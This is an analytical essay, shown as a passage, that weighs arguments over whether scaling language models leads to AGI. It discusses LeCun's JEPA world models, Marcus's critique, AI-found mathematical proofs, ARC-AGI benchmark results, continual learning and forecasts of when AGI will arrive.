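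*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's figures with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon for this real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR would expect some gap because its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, unlike most jobs.

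These results suggest that compounding errors still matter in work where mistakes are hard to detect. A programming agent can repair a large share of its mistakes because tests show immediately that something has gone wrong. Choosing a poor research question produces no error message. If agents repair a much smaller share of their mistakes in such work, errors will accumulate much as LeCun describes. This may partly explain Naam's gap, but missing context and vague instructions would also produce a gap, and his figures cannot separate these causes.

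### World models

LeCun's other main argument is about the data language models learn from. In the interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he estimated the internet's public text at 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes, which is lower than his current estimate. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. By comparison, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes per second, the child has taken in about a quadrillion bytes, 50 times as much as all that text.

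The comparison shows that text is a small part of the data in the world, but bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. Children born blind receive far less data by this measure and still grow up with general intelligence, although they have touch, hearing and a body to experiment with. The repetition in video is also useful, since a learner needs to see a regularity many times to pick it up. LeCun's numbers therefore make it plausible that text leaves something out, but they don't show that the missing part is necessary for intelligence.

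LeCun's next premise is that researchers cannot simply apply next-token prediction to the physical world. A language model can give a probability to every token because its vocabulary is small enough to list. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the differences between those frames are noise. If someone pushes a glass off a table, an observer can predict that it will fall and probably break, but not where each splinter will land. LeCun argues that a model trained to predict every pixel wastes resources on such unpredictable details.

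His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what will happen. It has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns an image or a stretch of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor, P, tries to work out the list for the next stretch from the list for the present one. For a robot, the predictor also takes the action a that the robot might perform. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the actual one:

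$$\text{error} = \left\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \right\rVert$$

Here x is what the camera has recorded so far and y is what it records next. Since the encoder never has to reproduce the picture, it can leave out the individual splinters and keep the fact that the glass broke. But the encoder could trivially make the error zero by giving the same list for every input. Designers have to prevent this, for example by computing the target E(y) with a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

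To plan with such a model, an engineer gives it a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. The software tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot performs the first action, looks again and repeats the search.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, who worked with LeCun at Meta, tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. The model controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and place it elsewhere. That was impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and people had to supply the goals as pictures.

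The paper also reports that the model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went, because it had to feed each one back in to make the next. Errors therefore compound in JEPA too. A robot can correct for them by observing the world after every action, just as a software agent can by running its tests. If LeCun thinks such corrections solve the problem for JEPA, he cannot use the formula (1−e)<sup>n</sup> to rule out agents built on language models.

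Other robotics researchers start from language models. The company Physical Intelligence built its π0.5 system, also from 2025, by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to output movements. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. Language pretraining seems to help because it supplies knowledge that robot recordings lack, such as which things in a bedroom belong in a laundry basket.

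AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to TechCrunch. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said then that it would start with fundamental research and, unlike an ordinary startup, which might have a product within a few months, would take longer. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but the evidence that it works still comes mainly from narrow laboratory tasks like those V-JEPA 2 was tested on.

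LeCun's view is still strongest on tasks in the physical world. But several definitions of AGI leave out physical skills, so he could be right about robots without having proved that language models offer no path to AGI. To prove that under those definitions, he would need to show that a system without a good physical world model also fails at law, accounting or research. Language models' progress in mathematics is evidence against such a failure, at least in one subject that needs no contact with the physical world.

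### Recombination and the mathematics of 2026

Marcus has argued for nearly 30 years that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data but badly under distribution shift, when the cases they are used on differ from that data. In October 2025 he called this the "core" weakness of neural networks and wrote that anyone who thought current methods were close to AGI was "delusional". A common, simpler version of this criticism is that language models only recombine text from their training data.

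Marcus relied heavily on an Apple paper from June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues' *The Illusion of Thinking*. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take 7 moves, and ten disks take 1,023. The models did well with few disks and failed completely beyond a certain number, even though the method is the same throughout. Marcus took this as evidence that they had not learned the method. Critics replied that the test required a model to write out hundreds of moves without a mistake, and that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for any number of disks. Writing that program is good evidence that a model has learned the general method, so the failure looks more like the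 sharp drop in accuracy that occurs in monotonous work.

Marcus also mentioned that OpenAI staff had embarrassed themselves that same month by announcing that GPT-5 had solved open problems from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had in fact found solutions that other people had already published, so it had retrieved the answers rather than discovered them.

But a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the same behavior with no outside force.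 Terence Tao describes this proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research system built around an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem in quantum computing. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have since read and understood the proof.

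A less famous result is even stronger evidence against the recombination argument. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. Most experts had believed that this was impossible, and a system that merely repeated the consensus in its training data would have said so too.

People contributed a lot in all these cases. They had posed the problems, often decades earlier, precisely enough for a solution to be recognizable. They had also written the mathematics that the models learned from and built the systems that divided the work among agents. In the Navier–Stokes case they may have contributed more. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October OpenAI published a proof that quantum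 Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The outside committee that accepted the proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, argued in September that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they had seemed. This is a reasonable complaint about credit and publicity, but a weak argument for a built-in limit. Human mathematicians also combine known methods, and if doing so can settle a Millennium Prize problem, then models that can only recombine known methods are not very limited. It would be a real limit if models could only do things close to worked examples in their training data, but the results of 2026 make that very hard to believe.

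Only the part of Marcus's criticism about reliability still holds. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, roughly 9 percent. That rate would be astonishing for a mathematician, but a job like accounting requires getting nearly every task right.

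Mathematics can live with a low success rate because checking a proof is so much easier than finding one. Suppose a single attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and that attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of m attempts succeeds is:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

With p = 0.001 and 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is above 99.99 percent. About ten of the attempts will be right, and a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, can pick them out, so repeated failure uses up only computing time. The Navier–Stokes agents worked as a team, so their attempts were not independent, but they could discard failures in the same way. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 10,000 attempts, and a person who could reliably tell which were right might not have needed the machine.

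Checking also helps in training, since graders for mathematics and code can be nearly perfect. This makes the results of 2026 a poor guide to how models will do on work that nobody can judge quickly. METR's judgment tasks, on which the models still did worse than people, are closer to that kind of work. But a lack of good graders limits the available training signal, whereas Marcus thought that neural networks themselves could not go far beyond their data in any subject.

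### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

The arguments so far rest partly on evidence, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof, which they say shows that no practical method can learn human-like cognition from data, whatever the architecture. "Practical" here means that the problem is tractable, so some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. When the time grows exponentially, even modest problems can take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

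They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and never gets faulty data. Their theorem is about the following task:

- There is a set of possible situations and a set of possible behaviors. In each situation, some behaviors count as human-like.
- The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation with a human-like behavior.
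- The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given size, that behaves in a human-like way more often than chance. The advantage over chance can be small.

The proof connects this task to a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, someone is given labeled examples and must decide whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast randomized method for thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Almost no computer scientists believe such a method exists.

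Now suppose the engineer did have a fast way to learn human-like behavior. Van Rooij and colleagues feed it the labeled examples from Hirahara's problem. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find one that beats chance, and testing it on new examples will show this. If the method finds nothing better than chance, no perfect program exists. The engineer could then solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

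In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of examples. Hirahara's result is about a learner that must cope with any distribution, including ones whose patterns are as hard to find as those in a well-encrypted message. The proof applies this result to human behavior, which has one particular distribution, without showing that this distribution is among the hard ones.

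This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases people care about. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, yet delivery companies find very good routes every day. If "human-like behavior" is replaced with "correct labels for photographs of cats and dogs", the same argument also implies that no computer can practically learn to tell cats from dogs, which computers have done well for more than a decade.

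Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to specify the distribution, and nobody has done that. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others. A system can learn quickly if its bias suits the data, so how hard human behavior is to learn depends on the system as well as the behavior.

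Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human cognition is complicated enough to be one of the hard cases. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about people that their theorem does not prove. The theorem also covers every method of learning from data, so if someone repaired it, LeCun's world models would be as intractable as the language models he wants to replace.

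## The argument that models do not learn the way people do

LeCun and Marcus predicted that language models would fail at certain things, and models have since done many of them. The argument that now carries most of the no-path claim accepts that models can prove theorems and fill in tax returns. It says that the way they acquired these skills is not the way a general intelligence would. It runs as follows:

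1. General intelligence requires learning new things quickly and keeping them.
2. Language models need vast amounts of training, and their weights stop changing when a company deploys them.
3. More data and computing power will enlarge their stock of skills without changing how they learn.
4. Therefore, scaling up current methods will not produce general intelligence.

The requirement that AGI learn quickly is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and people who define AGI by performance alone can reject that requirement. Even if AGI does require fast learning, and models learn slowly during training and then stop learning, it follows only that today's models are not AGI. The claim that there is no path from them to AGI also needs the premise that scaling does not improve learning itself.

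### Sample efficiency, transfer and continual learning

Suppose a company hires an analyst to write its weekly sales report. The company subtracts returns from sales in the week customers send the goods back, not the week they bought them. She gets this wrong in her first report, and her manager explains the rule.

- Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given standard. The analyst may need one correction, while a slower colleague needs thirty.
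- Transfer is improvement on tasks that the learner did not practice. The transfer from task A to task B is the score on B after practicing A, minus the score on B before. In her third week the analyst has to calculate sales commissions, which nobody has taught her, and she realizes that returns should reduce those too.
- Continual learning, for the analyst, is lasting improvement from experience after she starts work, which corresponds to a model's deployment. In her fourth week she has learned a dozen other rules, still handles returns correctly without a reminder, and is no worse at Excel than when she arrived.

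A worker can have any of these abilities without the others. One might understand the rule at once and forget it over the weekend. Another might need thirty corrections but then never repeat the mistake. A third might have to learn the rule separately for every report.

A language model agent would probably understand the rule from one sentence and apply it to commissions in the same session. The next day it would have to rely on a saved note, and whether that counts as learning depends on the definition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* defines continual learning as a change in a model's behavior when it meets new observations, without retraining from scratch. An agent that rereads its notes could meet that definition even if its weights stay fixed. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, insists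 that learning requires the weights to change.

### Patel and the macrophages

Patel based his first version of the argument, a June essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), on his attempts to use language models at work. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to clean up transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve. His human editors had improved by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what his audience liked.

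He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through written feedback. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the feedback and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the feedback becomes, and written feedback is all that an ordinary user can give a model.

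Patel grants that models learn within a session. If he rewrites several bad paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph get better, but it loses this understanding of his taste when the session ends.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist thought AI would struggle with her work, which had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel thinks this answer misses that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small task they do. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and next week she will have another small task specific to that laboratory.

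The researcher was surely right about macrophages, and Patel is right that a hand-built training program for every such task would cost more than it saved. But the example is weaker if the agent can build the program itself. A coding agent could ask the biologist to label some slides, train a small classifier on them and check its accuracy. In June 2025 Patel thought it "really hard" for a model to create its own practice like this. Agents have since become far better programmers, so it is now reasonable to expect this for tasks with clear labels, like this one. It would not help much with editing to Patel's taste, because he can say that a clip is dull but cannot write a program to score dullness.

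### Sutton, Sutskever and Karpathy

Sutton made a more fundamental objection in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, when it should learn what happens as a result of its own actions. An agent that learns from experience predicts an outcome, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model in conversation may be able to say what the user will probably reply, but the network does not change if the reply is different. Sutton also said that such models have no goal, so there is no fact about which response is right.

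The complaint about goals applies to pretraining but less to the models people now use, because RL with verifiable rewards gives them the goal of satisfying a grader. When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton replied that proving things is a kind of computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned by acting. His best argument is what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any mind that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. A worker becomes useful by learning about her own small part of the world, including what particular clients like, and no training set could have contained that.

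In 2026 Sutton founded a startup, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. He calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He repeated his main complaint, that "the weights never change", in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with investors he had talked to about his company earlier that day. But he also said that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends", and Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining. They want to train a large model from scratch with algorithms that learn how to learn while they learn the material. Sutton's claim here is narrower than in his interview with Patel, where he called language models the wrong place to start. It allows for something much like a language model, as long as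 a different algorithm adjusts its weights.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, emphasizes transfer. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He imagined one student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career. He compared models to the first student, but said they are more extreme because developers train them on every programming contest they can find.

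*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research from 2026 onward. By then his company had raised $3 billion and disclosed very little about its work. Models improved faster in 2026 than talk of an end to scaling would suggest, but AI companies publish too little for outsiders to know how much of the improvement came from new ideas.

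Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents were about a decade from working like real employees, partly because a user cannot tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thinks people build up something like a context window during the day and condense it into the brain's equivalent of weights while they sleep. Language models have no such step. In January 2026 he wrote that agents had gone from producing about a fifth of his code in November to about four fifths in December. He found them much more useful, but that is not direct evidence of whether they can remember what users tell them.

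### How ARC-AGI tests the learning of unseen rules

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure how quickly a system learns something new. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, for example by filling in enclosed areas or continuing a pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule from those examples and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so knowing the answers to old puzzles does not help directly.

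People find these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-2, which has harder rules, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores depend on the number of actions as well as on finishing, so a player who wins by trying everything scores badly. The designers tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

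| Version | Early result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.26% (leading models at launch) | 100% with its reasoning preserved, 70.3% with only its own notes |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 70.3 percent, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so the 24 percent is not directly comparable with a commercial model's score. The best contest entry of 2026 reached 91.25 percent on the same test.

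Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. ARC Prize (2026) launched it as a test that people pass completely and leading models fail. In May, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 percent, and ARC Prize used the models' logs to try to explain why in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in September.

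Part of this jump came from a change in the test setup. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the provider's software also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning preserved, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

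Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, so setup alone does not explain the improvement. With preserved reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The designers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but they found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

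Astra also invented a compact notation to record where objects were, how they affected each other and what it planned to do. Sutton told Sequoia that no system in the field learned a model of its world and then planned with it, and Javed added that none used abstractions it had discovered itself. Astra seems to have done both, although only in small worlds.

These results are strong evidence against the premise that scaling leaves learning unchanged, at least for learning within a session. In about six months, models with fixed weights went from failing at unfamiliar games to beating the typical person at them. The games used for scoring were not public. A skeptic can still reply that developers may have trained the newer models on thousands of similar games, and *ARC Prize 2025* had already warned that reasoning scores depend on how well a model's training covers the subject. But practice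 that makes a system quicker at learning new games is a kind of progress in learning.

The games are also much simpler than a job. Their rules and goals never change, and players do not have to remember what they learned months earlier. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether models can invent new ideas, but will not measure whether an assistant gets better at working for one employer over six months, which is Patel's standard.

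### Notes, retrieval and long context as a substitute for changed weights

The most practical reply to Patel is that a model does not need new weights if it can look things up. What a model does next depends on its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. A model shown four correctly completed invoices will usually fill in the fifth the same way. An agent can extend this by saving files and searching them later, which is called retrieval.

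ARC-AGI-3 provides good evidence for this reply. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run on an open model and store confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system does not train any weights on the test games. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues, who wrote the winning paper in the 2026 contest, gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search that record with code.

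In the biologist's laboratory, an agent could keep a folder of labeled slides and look at them before each decision. It could do the same for later tasks. The analyst's rule about returns is an even easier case, because it fits in one sentence.

Notes work less well when the reason for something is longer than the thing itself. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the automatic summary of their session had left out why they made it. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's notes evidently also left out some of what it had worked out. In the standard setup, Astra wrote its own notes, and good notes would have helped its score, yet it scored 37 points lower than when the software preserved its reasoning.

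The size of the context window is another limit. A large window commonly holds a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words, or about six days of full-time reading. A year of work experience contains far more than that, so an agent has to decide what to look up, and it cannot search for a lesson it does not know it needs. Models are also worse at combining many related facts spread through a long context than at finding one of them.

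Some skills can hardly be written down. Javed mentions people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and take two or three years to learn to walk again by watching their feet. No set of instructions would let them do it on the first day. Sutton makes a similar point about concepts. Training created all the concepts a language model uses, and he wants that process to continue after deployment, which adding text to the context does not achieve.

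How much this matters depends on the job. Lawyers and programmers already keep much of their knowledge in documents, so a good filing system may be enough in those fields. It is a much poorer substitute in a craft, or in work that depends on a colleague's unstated preferences. Even Astra's success with its own notation depended on its ability to express new ideas in symbols.

### Retraining as slow continual learning

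One reply is that models already learn continually, but slowly, because companies release new ones every few months and each can learn from what happened to the last. Companies could then speed this up. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel's June essay that developers might add a training run on recent work every week and eventually every day. Patel himself describes a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialized agents could do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, which would learn from them in batches.

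Patel predicted in December 2025 that AI labs would release something called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress but well short of human level. Some people at the labs were more hopeful. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a solution in 2026.

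The clearest products of this kind come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Javed names two of its models, Tab and Composer, as examples of continual learning. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. Cursor records which suggestions people accept, pools the data from many users and updates the model's weights. The company reported in September 2025 that a version trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 percent more often. That is a worthwhile improvement for the average user, but Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific and does not want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the shared model learns.

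Douglas's forecast looks too optimistic if a solution means an assistant whose weights improve as it works for one person. Patel's modest prediction has held up better, although Cursor began updating Tab before he made that prediction.

Individual updates are difficult because of catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights, so adjusting them to fit one new example also changes weights used for other skills, and the example contains no information about which weights to leave alone. In a large and varied batch, examples of the old skills counteract harmful changes, but a single user's corrections don't provide such a batch. Updating on every conversation would also be dangerous because malicious users could teach a model to be racist, as Transformer points out.

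Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that a new example would change a few weights a lot and the rest very little. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, which keeps adding a few new units with random weights to the network. The best evidence for continual backpropagation concerns a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn anything new. In an experiment by Sutton's group, a network learned to tell one pair of image categories apart, then another pair, and so on. With ordinary training, its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89 percent early in the series to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevented most of this kind of loss. Nobody has shown that the combination works in a network the size of a leading language model, and Sutton expects the work to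 take another couple of years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the gap between people and models is one of degree. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both are improving. He also thought that some fine-tuning and a little RL would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody had made this easy to use because models had more pressing weaknesses. This is a good reply to the idea that current methods cannot learn on the job at all. But Greenblatt concedes that they learn inefficiently, and a model that needed hundreds of graded attempts to learn each of a manager's preferences would be a poor substitute for an employee.

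The sample efficiency of neural networks is not fixed either. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, with no internet text. It scored 44 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, well above GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the internet. The network can do nothing except these puzzles, and people still solve nearly all of them without training, but the result shows that language models need so much data partly because of how developers train them.

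### Pretraining as evolution

By one common estimate, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets roughly 200,000 times as much. Critics often treat this ratio as proof that models learn badly, but the ratio counts only words. By LeCun's figures, a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than the model once sight is included.

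Karpathy has a better reason to distrust the comparison. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already set up its brain, not because it learned from experience. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a crude way for engineers to reach a starting point that animals inherit. If he is right, the proper comparison is between a person's learning and a model's learning after pretraining. ARC-AGI-3 makes roughly that comparison, and Astra did better than people.

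But evolution and pretraining provide very different things. The human genome holds about 3 billion base pairs, which is at most 750 megabytes of information. That is far too little to specify the connections of a brain, so the genome must mostly supply a way of learning. Pretraining supplies some of that, along with an enormous number of facts. Karpathy thinks the facts may even get in the way, and would like to separate out what he calls the cognitive core, a smaller model that can still reason but has lost much of the memorized knowledge.

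Sutskever also argues that evolution may explain why people see and walk so well, but it had no chance to prepare them for programming or algebra. A teenager still learns these from a tiny fraction of the examples a model needs, and he takes this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm. Algebra plausibly draws on older abilities that evolution did shape, such as language and spatial reasoning. But if that explained the difference, one would expect a pretrained model to learn a new profession from a few textbooks and some practice, and developers still find it worthwhile to train on large numbers of examples.

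The comparison with evolution also does not cover learning after deployment. Even if pretraining corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, the zebra keeps learning once it can run. It learns where the water is and which parts of the plain have lions, and it remembers these things, whereas a model that relies on written notes has to reread them.

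## Whether a missing breakthrough means that AGI is far off

Suppose that language models really cannot learn as people do, and that no amount of scaling will change this. AGI would then need an idea that nobody has yet worked out, but that alone does not put it many years away. Written out in full, the argument from the no-path claim to the distance claim has these steps:

1. Current methods, however far companies scale them, will not produce AGI.
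2. The missing idea is large, so finding it and building a working system around it would take many years at the usual pace of research.
3. Nobody is already close to working it out.
4. AI will not speed up the search very much.
5. Therefore, AGI is many years away.

Skeptics tend to argue at length for the first step and leave the next three unstated.

### The case for a long wait

Skeptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 with a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 percent of respondents said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described the result as being about language models, though the question covered all current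 approaches.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, 53 percent were in North America, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent is probably a share of fewer than 475 people.

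The survey question was about whether scaling would work, not when AGI would arrive. Researchers would have answered "unlikely" whether they expected a new method within three years or in a century. The survey therefore supports only the first step of the argument. Even AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, where progress has been slow, found "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level agents and suggested that researchers might already have most of the building blocks.

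The survey also asked about reasoning, and 61.8 percent of those who answered these questions thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logical formulas, would make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Language models have since solved famous problems in mathematics, with symbolic programs mostly checking the proofs. Many respondents apparently overestimated how much was missing, at least for mathematics.

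Patel offers a better reason to think the missing idea is large. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he points out that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each once looked like the last obstacle to AGI. Models acquired all three and still could not do most office jobs. He thinks AI companies will have made a lot of progress on continual learning by 2030, and that AGI will again turn out to need something else.

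Patel also doubts that continual learning will arrive all at once. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and developers were still improving that ability five years later. If continual learning follows the same course, his estimates of five to ten years for it to reach the human level and "the next decade or two" for AGI as he defines it seem reasonable. The pattern he describes is real, but experts have also said that an ability needs a breakthrough and then seen more training produce it. Together, these patterns are a reason for wide uncertainty, which Patel's range partly reflects.

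A late-2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people expect AGI soon, makes a much more confident forecast. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. The main argument is again that AI learns too slowly for scaling to make up the difference. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II, more than 2,500 times the author's generous estimate for a human professional. The author also thinks nobody has any particular reason to expect the missing knowledge soon.

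That last point supports uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with odds of a thousand to one. Suppose that only one idea is missing, that it is equally likely to turn up in any year, and that such an idea takes T years to find on average. The probability of finding it within t years is:

$$P(\text{found within } t) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

The chance of finding a single missing idea within seven years is below 1 in 1,000 only if finding it takes at least about 7,000 years on average. The author could reply that several ideas are missing. If each takes ten years on average and work on one cannot start until the previous one is found, the chance of finding two within seven years is about 16 percent, and the chance of finding three is about 3 percent. The chance falls below 1 in 1,000 only if at least five such ideas are missing.

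The other way to defend the number is to argue that development takes too long even after the discovery. Another essay on the forum argues that a new approach is extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI within seven years. A commenter replied that in 2018 hardly anyone took language models seriously, and that seven years later they could pass nearly any written exam. The essay's author answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. This is a fair answer, and it makes a wait of ten years or more quite plausible, but it does not make a shorter one nearly impossible. The first essay also asked why language models had never produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field, but within a year they had produced many.

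### How often new paradigms arrive

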